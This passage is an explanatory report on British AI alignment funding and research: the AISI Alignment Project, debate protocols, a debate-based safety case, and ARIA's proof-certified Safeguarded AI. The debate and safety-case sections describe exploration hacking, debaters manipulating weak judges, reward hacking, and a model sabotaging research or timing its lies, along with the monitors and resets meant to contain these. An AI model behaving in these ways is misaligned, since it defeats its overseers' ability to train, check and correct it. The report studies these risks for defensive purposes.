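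Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process itself. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors, and an optimiser chooses each step. With an ordinary optimiser, the model moves like a ball rolling through a landscape whose height is the loss. The ball loses energy as if through friction and eventually comes to rest in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and so keeps moving. Its position follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in any region, though not exactly where it will be at a given moment.

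The grant will pay for tests of the method at a meaningful scale. The researchers will also test whether a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the parts of a language model that compare words with one another, speeds up training and improves the results. This change is probably the "symmetry breaking" in the project's title. An attention block compares two lists of numbers, and rotating both lists in the same way doesn't change the result, so many settings of the parameters produce the same model. In a frictionless system, a symmetry like this keeps some quantity fixed, as a spinning top keeps its angular momentum, which restricts where the ball can go.

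The last step in the plan, from predictable training to aligned behaviour, is the most doubtful. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that infinitely many functions can fit the same training data but behave differently on other data. Knowing how likely training is to reach each kind of solution therefore helps only if one also knows which kinds are aligned. Silverstein and Ganguli intend to examine whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

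None of these three projects tries to settle which values a model should have. Another Stanford project, led by John Duchi, comes closer. It will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. This could help with the problem in the hospital example, where raters can change the result by misstating their ranking. A fourth Stanford researcher, Benjamin Van Roy, who also works on Duchi's project, has his own grant to model mathematically how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

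AISI wrote its accounts of the projects when it announced the awards, so they describe plans. A six-month project that began in March 2026 would have ended in September, while a two-year project will run until 2028. At the end, each team must submit a report on its findings, and the Alignment Project's staff check whether the team has achieved the agreed outcomes. A team can pass this check even if its idea turns out to be wrong, provided it carried out the study well. It should pass, because teams would soon stop reporting negative results if the fund punished them.

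### Companies as funders

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, enough for 12 average grants. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support the fund. These companies sell AI models or access to them, so they are helping to pay for research that may reveal faults in their own products. They could try to influence which projects win funding or what the winners publish.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant doesn't affect the selection process and only pays for more projects that had already passed expert review. The dates partly support this. Full proposals were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, so its money can hardly have shaped the shortlist. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the first day, and the rules allow each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria".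 A charity could use this rule to check that a project fits its statutes, but a company could also use it to mark down a proposal to test its own chatbot.

The rules provide for conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and these provisions were presumably needed. Transformer reported at the launch that Zico Kolter, a member of the fund's advisory board, also sits on OpenAI's board. UK AISI lists another adviser, Sydney Levine, as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also an adviser, and the organisation he founded won a grant. The advisers' role is to guide the direction of the research, while a panel and a selection board choose the projects, so these ties do not necessarily mean that anyone voted on their own grant. Good advisers without such ties would be hard to find in a field this small. But AISI could easily remove the doubt by publishing who sat on the panel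 and who stepped aside from which decision.

Grantees' freedom to publish is less well protected. UK AISI says any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and advises applicants to check the requirements with their funder before sharing results. AISI's own grants come with a standard agreement, but other funders may set different terms. A team that finds a serious flaw in a company's model while funded by that company could therefore face a restriction that a publicly funded team would not. Grantees own what they produce, but the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others, so a company can't buy exclusive rights to a safety method simply by paying into the fund.

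The objection matters less for the three projects above than for tests of commercial products. A theorem about persuasion applies to every company's models, and no company has much reason to suppress it. Fairness is another reason to take the money, since it is reasonable to ask companies to contribute if they benefit from alignment research they didn't pay for. OpenAI itself argues that laboratories have no particular advantage in many kinds of enquiry, and that outside research matters most if today's dominant methods don't scale. On balance the fund is better off with the £5.6 million, but it should bar funders from vetoing or delaying publication, except perhaps for a short delay while a company fixes a security hole.

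### The second round

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it also promised that applications for a second round would open that summer. The plan was still on its website in March. By 13 August, AISI had updated the site to say, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run further academic grant programmes and referred researchers to its grants page for news of them.

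More than 700 teams had failed in the first round, and the rules invited them to revise their proposals and apply again. Some will have spent the spring doing so. A company can absorb the cancellation of the second round, but a university researcher who has kept a position open for a new colleague may have to give it up. People from other disciplines, whom the fund had tried hard to attract, can return to their old subjects. AISI may still replace the second round with something as large, perhaps using some of the extra money that the Treasury promised it in October.

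## Research inside government: the UK institute and AI debate

The AISI team that ran the Alignment Project also did its own research. The method most closely associated with the team is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, left Google DeepMind for the institute, where he started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist.

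### What a state gets for its salaries

In November 2025, AISI reported on alignment evaluations of three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. Academics rarely get to examine a model before its release. Testers who do can ask the developer to fix any faults they find before anyone relies on the model.

The developers allow this voluntarily. A company could withdraw its cooperation or attach conditions, and would be most tempted to when it expected a bad result. Testing a model also takes less access than changing its training. In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says that research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the newest models goes most smoothly inside an AI company. Theoretical research needs neither, which may be one reason the alignment team did so much of it.

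Access to models may soon become harder to get. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, expects developers to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods, and perhaps to refuse them to outsiders who haven't invested heavily in security. A government institute should find it easier than a non-profit to get access. In 2026, the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked Irving what he could do at AISI that he couldn't do at a company. He first mentioned its closeness to the national security agencies, which hold some of the information needed to judge the risks.

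Irving also cited the institute's closeness to policy. In its 2026 recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, AISI advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Within days of Irving's arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. He also found that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Foreign officials took the findings of independent testing groups more seriously when AISI presented them alongside its own. Irving was recruiting for the institute when he gave this account, but the Seoul example is quite specific.

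The third advantage is independence from developers. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed before caution. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company. He now calls that "a bad take" because he thinks the companies' safety teams have settled on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink.

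AISI's independence has limits. Some of the developers whose models it tests help pay for the Alignment Project, and they control which unreleased models AISI can test. The wider government is also developing closer ties to these companies. According to HM Treasury, a new British laboratory for biological threats will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. AISI's researchers don't depend on any company for their salaries, though, which makes it easier to publish unwelcome results.

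### Budget and staff

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that it was due to receive £240 million under the government's June 2025 spending plans. DSIT (2025) later divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 and said it would "maintain current operations". The annual amount is 9% less than the £66 million for 2025/26, before adjusting for inflation.

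The additional £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 equals two years of that budget. If AISI received it in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. None of the new money is reserved for alignment. Alignment work could get a share of the part for research, but it will have to compete with work on more immediate dangers. The Straits Times reports that two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. After those shutdowns, ministers will probably ask about cyber attacks before alignment.

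The institute has grown quickly. An older description on AISI's website mentions over 30 technical staff, and by August 2026 AISI reported more than 100.

### How a debate works

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long and complicated change to a computer program, which a human expert would need days to review. In a debate, the first AI system writes the change and claims that it works, and the second looks for a flaw. Suppose the second says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first responds by tracing the function step by step. The second disputes a step that uses a library of ready-made code, saying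 that the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes another version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed. The system that is right about the version wins the debate and gets the reward, and reinforcement learning makes both systems more likely to argue in ways that win.

Each round replaces a claim with a smaller one that it depends on. If the debaters halve the disputed part of the argument every time, they get from a million steps to a single one in 20 rounds. The judge never sees most of the argument. The method relies on each debater knowing that the other could have attacked anywhere, just as a strong Go player avoids a bad move because of the reply it would allow, even if nobody plays that reply.

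The 2018 paper uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to describe the power of debate. It models the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies a proof for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in the larger class NP. With two debaters and a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. No efficient method for solving all PSPACE problems is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

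*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds a result about how much human work debate requires. For any problem that debate can decide, the judge needs to check only a small number of places in the transcript. That number grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of checks.

These theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the small question at the end. Even an AI system that could beat every human at every task would not be a perfect player in this sense.

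### When nobody can find the flaw

Researchers learned what goes wrong with imperfect debaters by watching people debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix one, known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could give a long, plausible argument with many parts, one of which was wrong, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

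An example with prime numbers shows why greater intelligence doesn't automatically solve the problem. A fast test can tell whether a very large number is prime, but no known fast method finds the factors of a number that isn't. If a number is the product of two large primes, a liar can say it is prime, divide the range of possible smaller factors into ten intervals, and claim that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest debater knows from the test that the number isn't prime, but can only guess which interval to challenge, and is wrong nine times out of ten. After another split into ten, the guess is wrong 99 times out of 100.

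One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But in the software example, the programmer would have to document every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any possible criticism, which makes debate much less useful as a shortcut.

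### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the shortcut and change the second debater's job. One system, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
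2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and the prover called the direction correctly, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If the prover called it wrongly, it loses by the same rule.
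4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat the procedure on it.
5. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

In the prime number example, the estimator can assign each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. The liar chooses an interval and has to bet that 90% is too low or too high. Suppose it bets on too low, and the truth about that interval is then revealed. Nine times out of ten there is no factor and the liar gains 0.1. The tenth time there is one and it loses 0.9, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting on too high also averages zero. Since the liar can't locate the flaw either, it no longer benefits from obfuscation.

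The main theorem has two halves. The first protects against dishonest provers. Whatever the prover does, some estimator can keep the prover's average gain close to what it deserves for correct answers, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. This holds even if the prover's subclaims are impossible to check. Under the second half, an honest prover can win if two assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the prover can answer every subclaim that might come up. A system that has a correct hunch about a research plan but can't explain the basis for it doesn't meet this assumption.

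The second is stability, meaning that small errors about the subclaims must not greatly affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. In their example, the claim is that most published studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof is certain to fail, so ρ = 100. When an honest prover has only fragile arguments, the estimator can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about everything. The protocol then rejects a true answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

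The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round, so the final round, with the human judge, outweighs all the earlier ones combined. But the honest prover's guaranteed average gain shrinks as levels are added. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the stakes run from 1/64 to 1 and the guaranteed gain is only 1/256. Each further level divides that gain by four, and the trainer has to detect it among the noise. The compute needed by the estimator also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

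An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof. Irving, who co-invented the protocol, is cautious about it. In his 2026 interview he said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

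### The safety case

A theorem about an idealised game isn't enough to decide whether a company may switch on a particular system. For that decision, AISI's researchers borrowed the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a system that doesn't exist yet, to find out what evidence a developer would need.

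The imagined system does AI research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. It could do great damage by sabotaging the research, for example with false results. One copy advises the staff but can't run any code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would otherwise take one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Questions that involve value judgments are excluded, so the hospital chatbot would not qualify.

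The argument for the research agent has four main claims, several of which depend on further ones:

| Claim | Evidence the sketch proposes | State of the evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Models with realistic computing power can play the debate game almost perfectly | A mathematical proof | Depends on the protocol |
| 1b. Training has settled down | Ever smaller gains from more training, and outputs that look reasonable | Obtainable |
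| 1c. It has settled on the best play and not on something worse | Results on much simpler games, and proof that the models aren't holding back | Weak, with one box left blank and no known method for the proof |
| 2a. Good debates give nearly the same answers as an examination of every possible argument | A mathematical proof | Depends on solving obfuscated arguments |
| 2b. That full examination would give true answers | Theory, and trial debates with human judges | Incomplete |
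| 2c. Small errors wouldn't change its answers | None | Blank |
| 3. The system stays as honest in use as it was in training | Continued training on its real work | Plausible if errors are tolerable |
| 4. The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The sealed data centre and its regular resets | Depends on the setting |

The biggest gap is in claim 1c. A model can resist change by avoiding certain strategies during training, so that the training never rewards them. For instance, a debater might withhold an excellent counterargument to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One of their ideas for detecting it is to keep training the estimator while holding the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover probably wasn't hiding a weakness. They say they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee, and they call their belief that exploration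 hacking is the main danger here "mostly a hunch".

Claim 2b depends on human judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones won't, and a system in training will find them. A debater might also use the same word in different senses in different branches of an argument. A judge who sees only one branch could miss this, and prover-estimator debate doesn't protect against it. Since human judges are too slow and expensive to rule on every debate, the sketch replaces them with an AI model that imitates them. The developer then has to show that the model imitates them faithfully and isn't secretly helping the debaters.

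Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody could yet make a strong case for alignment on this basis. They published the sketch to identify the research needed, and it works well as a list of things to fund. Several of its gaps correspond to questions in the Alignment Project's call.

### Why the use must tolerate errors

Debate training can at best limit how often a system errs. Suppose that a system gives a wrong answer once in a thousand times, and that its errors are independent. The probability of at least one error in 1,000 answers is

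1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. If a single wrong answer could cause a catastrophe, nobody should use such a system. If a catastrophe takes at least five wrong answers, the probability falls to about 0.4%. That changes as the system goes on working. Over 10,000 answers, the chance of five or more errors is about 97%, which shows why the company in the sketch has to reset the data centre and keep retraining the system.

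A misaligned system's errors might not be independent. It could be honest about everything unimportant and tell its few undetected lies when their combined effect would do harm. The sketch therefore assumes that every error is as harmful as it can be. Safety then depends on how many bad actions a disaster would require and whether the system could complete that many before its next retraining.

As an extra check on finished research papers, another version of the model debates each one several times, and the company uses a paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, it would have a 0.1% chance of passing three. That calculation again assumes the debates are independent, which is doubtful when the same model with the same blind spots conducts all three.

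*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general by the standards of established safety engineering. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a product's life to identify and reduce hazards. The alignment version tends to be written after development to justify deploying a finished system. The criticism is fair for many of these documents, but less so for the debate sketch, which begins by choosing the use and prescribes how to train the system. However, the sketch contains little about particular accidents and who would suffer from them.

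### Debate in experiments

In the early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, people debated questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after listening to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up. Weaker AI judges reached 76% accuracy, up from 48% without help, and human judges reached 88%, up from 60%.

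These debates are useful largely because debaters can quote from the hidden story, which gives the judge facts to go on. An AI system that is better than people at research will understand more from the same evidence, but it won't have a hidden text that settles the matter. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the gains hadn't carried over to settings where the debaters' information is closer to the judge's.

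More recent experiments test debate where the debaters are simply more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer to what a developer would do, since it uses the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. RLAIF is a variant of RLHF in which an AI model, not a person, compares the answers. The judge was weaker than the models being trained, stayed unchanged throughout, and did not have its verdicts corrected against an answer key. This is a hard test because models can learn the judge's weaknesses during training. Models trained through debate exploited those weaknesses less than models trained with ordinary RLAIF.

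*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. The paper itself found that human judges corrected their mistakes after following a debate, which is encouraging for debates judged by people. Weaker AI judges did not, and this is a bigger problem for the safety case than the manipulation, because the sketch relies on an AI model to imitate human judges, as do most affordable forms of training. If the model doesn't correct a mistake when a person would, it rewards the wrong debater. The paper proposes using several judges at once, which helps if they have different weaknesses.

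*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tests an assumption behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held. This supports debate as long as the model's beliefs are true, but the same effect makes a model's false beliefs more convincing.

The debates in these experiments are all far shorter than those in the theory. Irving says that present models can manage only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can argue for hours, so the 20 rounds in the million-step example are out of reach for now. He expects much stronger models to do better, so today's experiments, whether their results favour debate or not, are weak evidence about the systems it is meant for.

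### The departures of 2026

Irving left AISI in 2026 to lead Resolution, which launched as Sequent. Half of its founding team came from AISI's alignment work, including Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other half came from Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. More colleagues from AISI's alignment team also joined Resolution. Irving and Pfau wrote the safety case sketch with two others.

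Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project, which had 800 applications to read, took almost seven months from its launch to its first awards. At about $1.33 to the pound, $160 million is £120 million, so one charity has given the departing researchers and their partners as much for alignment alone as the Treasury has added for all of AISI's work.

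Irving says he left for family reasons, because his partner was better off in the United States. He started a non-profit, Resolution, instead of joining a company so that it would be free to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles to alignment. He also wanted to avoid the pull towards the few approaches that companies favour. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to use AI heavily to speed up its research, particularly in theory, where a proof is easier to check than a hunch about an experiment.

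He still defends working for government. Asked whether safety researchers at AI companies were wrong to stay there, he said that "on the margin they are in fact wrong, and many of them should leave". The companies already have many such people, so one more adds less there than at an institute with few. He does not want all of them to leave at once. He remains an adviser to AISI, and used his farewell post to invite experienced researchers to apply for his old job. He told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented juniors than senior people, so his own position may be among the hardest to fill. Resolution says it pays well above academic and non-profit levels, which may make it harder for AISI to compete.

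AISI still does alignment work, most visibly by testing models. Its Alignment Red Team, which is separate from the team that Irving's colleagues left, attacks the newest models to find misalignment. According to Built In's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement from early 2026, the Red Team's staff also assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems and review companies' own assessments of that risk. In April 2026, AISI published updated methods for testing whether a model would sabotage AI safety research, the same danger that the debate safety case was meant to rule out. AISI advertised for staff for a Model Transparency team in June, in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, and the Red Team was still inviting applications in July.

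The longer outside projects also continue. In August 2026 UK AISI still offered grantees support from its Alignment team, though several of the people who could provide it had left. The same team ran the competition, so the departures may also have contributed to the cancellation of the second round.

Testing makes good use of the early access to models and the attention of ministers that only a state institute has. Theory needs these much less, so Resolution can probably pursue debate at least as well from Berkeley. Britain still has a use for people who understand the theory, because if a company one day presents a safety case based on debate, AISI will need someone who can tell whether the gaps in the argument have been filled.

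## Staged funding for mathematical guarantees: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

While debate aims to train AI systems to be honest, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme, funds a way of using systems that may not be honest. Whenever such a system produces a plan or a piece of software, it must also supply a mathematical proof that the result stays within stated limits. People can check the proof without trusting the system, so its honesty matters much less.

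The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also backs the Alignment Project, funds Safeguarded AI. Britain set up ARIA in 2022 as its version of DARPA, the American defence research agency, to fund risky research with little bureaucracy.

### One director, one budget

A programme director at ARIA has much more say over funding than any one person has in AISI's competition. Each director writes a thesis, a public document arguing that some technical capability is possible and valuable and that nobody is likely to develop it without ARIA. The director then divides the work into technical areas and invites proposals for each. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's latest call for proposals, expert reviewers comment on the applications, but the director recommends which to fund and has to justify the choice inside the agency. ARIA judges the projects as a set, so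 a good proposal can be rejected because it duplicates another.

This much discretion invites suspicion. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that one American-owned company set up its British arm three weeks before its £6 million deal with ARIA began. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, told the reporters it was unclear how such awards benefit the UK, as the law behind ARIA requires. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK, and that contracts with foreign organisations ensure the benefits return to Britain.

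David Dalrymple, a software engineer, was Safeguarded AI's first director. His thesis of early 2024 led to the programme's three technical areas. Teams in the first would develop mathematical languages and software for describing the world, stating what must not happen and checking proofs. ARIA opened this area with a call worth £3.5 million (ARIA, 2024). In the second, one non-profit would get £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Teams in the third would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA offered ten of these teams £5.4 million for a first phase and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million (ARIA, 2024).

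Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple, writes in her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan also had a political aim. Successful demonstrations were meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output first. The programme started in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027.

### How the proof works

Suppose a small island gets its electricity from wind turbines, a diesel generator and a battery. The operator wants an AI system to decide when to run the generator. Burning too much diesel is expensive, but if the battery runs empty, the island has a blackout.

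The operator first needs a world model, a mathematical description of how likely each outcome is after each possible action. In this example, the AI system proposes a plan for the next 24 hours. According to the world model, the plan gives the battery a two-thirds chance of gaining one unit of charge in each hour and a one-third chance of losing one, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. The battery starts with seven units and is too big to fill in a day.

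The second is a specification, a precise statement of what must not happen. Here it is that the charge must not reach zero, except with a very small probability ε:

P(violation) ≤ ε

The operator chooses ε = 1% per day. On an island that already has frequent blackouts, it might be fairer to limit how much the plan adds to the risk. Ammann gives such a limit as an example of a specification, measuring the probability of harm against what would happen if the AI did nothing.

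The third is a verifier, a small program that checks the proof. The AI system has to submit a certificate with its plan. In this case the certificate is a formula that gives every charge level x a risk score:

V(x) = (1/2)^x

An empty battery scores 1, one unit scores 1/2, two units score 1/4, and so on. The verifier checks that:

1. an empty battery scores at least 1, and no level has a negative score
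2. at every other level, the average score an hour later is no higher than the score now, or ⅔V(x + 1) + ⅓V(x − 1) ≤ V(x)
3. the score at the start is no higher than ε

With three units in the battery, for example, the score is 1/8, and the average an hour later is ⅔ × 1/16 + ⅓ × 1/4, which is also 1/8. The two are equal at every other level too. The starting score is 1/128, or about 0.8%, so the plan passes.

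These checks are enough because the average score can't rise during the day. Over a very large number of days that all begin with seven units, the average starts at 1/128 and is still at most 1/128 at midnight, even if the score is frozen at 1 whenever the battery runs out. Each day with a blackout ends with a score of 1, so blackouts can't happen on more than one day in 128. With six units at the start, the score would be 1/64, or about 1.6%, and the verifier would reject the plan. A rejected plan may still be safe, but the AI system hasn't shown that it is.

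Mathematicians call V a supermartingale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team at the University of Birmingham, led by Mirco Giacobbe, that works on certificates of this type. Nobody could guess such a formula for a real grid. Ammann suggests training a neural network to serve as V, because a certificate may be extremely hard to find but is much easier to check. The AI system then finds the certificate, and people have to trust only the verifier, the specification and the world model.

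### When the world model is wrong

The certificate is a proof about the world model. If the real island behaves differently, the limit of 1% may not hold:

| What the weather really does | Chance of a blackout within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Behaves as the world model predicts | 0.55% |
| Gives each hour only a 50% chance of adding charge | 15% |
| Stays the same all day, with a two-thirds chance of wind | 33% |

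In the last case, the world model correctly gives each hour a two-thirds chance of adding charge. But the hours aren't independent, so on one day in three there is no wind and the battery is empty after seven hours. The verifier would approve the plan in all three cases, because the certificate is equally correct in each.

The operator can reduce this problem by making a weaker claim. Ammann wants the programme's languages to handle both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that can't be quantified exactly. For example, the islanders might say only that the chance of gaining charge is at least 60% in every hour, whatever has happened so far. The certificate then becomes (2/3)^x, and the battery has to start with 12 units instead of seven, which means burning more diesel. The certificate still gives no protection on a completely windless day, when the chance of gaining charge is zero.

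Another safeguard is to check the world model against events as they happen. The model gives a probability of only 1 in 243 that the battery loses charge in every one of the first five hours. If that happened, a monitor could hand over to a backup controller, and the battery would still have two units of charge while the generator started. Ammann proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. But the monitor needs time to detect a problem, so it does little against a sudden failure.

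### The plan changes

The machine-learning area did not get past its preparatory phase. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals for the £18 million grant. According to fundsforNGOs, the funded work would have adapted a leading commercial model to build world models and reason reliably about them. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, he recalls the agency's chief technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that he could. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA cancelled the competition.

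Dalrymple's reason was that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought companies would soon develop most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tools. If his forecast is right, this was a good use of the power to redirect money. But Britain lost the chance to have a diverse board oversee how the new organisation developed and released its AI, as ARIA had wanted. Relying on commercial models means relying on the companies' own boards for that oversight.

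ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications as well. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper could have been the safe way to offer the public dangerous models that were otherwise unavailable, but few people have a reason to go through one if they can use such a model directly. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. If Resolution is right that developers will withhold some of their best models, ARIA may have given up on the hypothesis too early.

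The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where AI has made attacks cheaper. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. The first applications teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few. The machine-learning applicants lost the chance of a grant, but ARIA had paid for the work on their proposals.

### What is open for funding

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity, more than twice what it had planned for the cancelled second phase of applications. It wanted three to six "blue teams" to build important software and prove its security, and one independent "red team" to attack it. Each blue team would get roughly £2.5–3.5 million.

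The work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build and verify for six weeks while the red team watches. In the seventh week the red team tries to break in, and in the eighth the blue teams study its report and agree a new target with ARIA. The schedule from September 2026 to November 2027 has room for about seven cycles. ARIA estimates computing costs of up to £200,000 per cycle, so a team could spend up to £1.4 million, roughly half of its grant, on computing. The teams will typically have two to four people.

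One of ARIA's sample targets is the software that decides which devices may join a company's private network. The specification would require that a device can find or reach a machine only if the device is authorised and company policy allows it. A proof would have to hold when the company adds a device, changes a key or withdraws someone's access. It would assume that the encryption works and that the company has identified its staff correctly, so it would still be valid if someone registered an intruder as an employee and the intruder got in.

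ARIA requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for such assumptions. The teams own the software, but if they take no steps to sell or deploy it within a year of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or make them release the code. Grantees of the Alignment Project have no comparable duty to publish.

By 15 October 2026 ARIA had funded eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from the containment of AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. Eight blue teams at £2.5 million each would use the whole £20 million and leave nothing for the red team. Even if the red team is one of the eight, the advertised minimum for all eight is £19.5 million. ARIA is still inviting blue teams to apply. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October as the latest cut-off. On 18 November ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page described the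 call as open, with quarterly reviews, but gave no date for the next review and said that a review might produce no awards. A team that started in March 2027 would have time for only about four cycles. The calls for work on the tools have closed.

### What the teams have produced

ARIA lists 22 theory teams in its *Safeguarded AI* programme, most of them at British universities. If they shared the first call's £3.5 million, each received about £160,000 on average. ARIA wants them to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of the new mathematical languages. By September 2026 it had marked at least seven of the projects as closed, which could mean either that a project finished or that ARIA stopped it.

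Two of the team leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on Lyapunov functions, which are certificates that a system settles down after a disturbance. The paper is about how to combine certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. A grid operator would need something like this, because nobody could analyse every generator and power line in a country at once.

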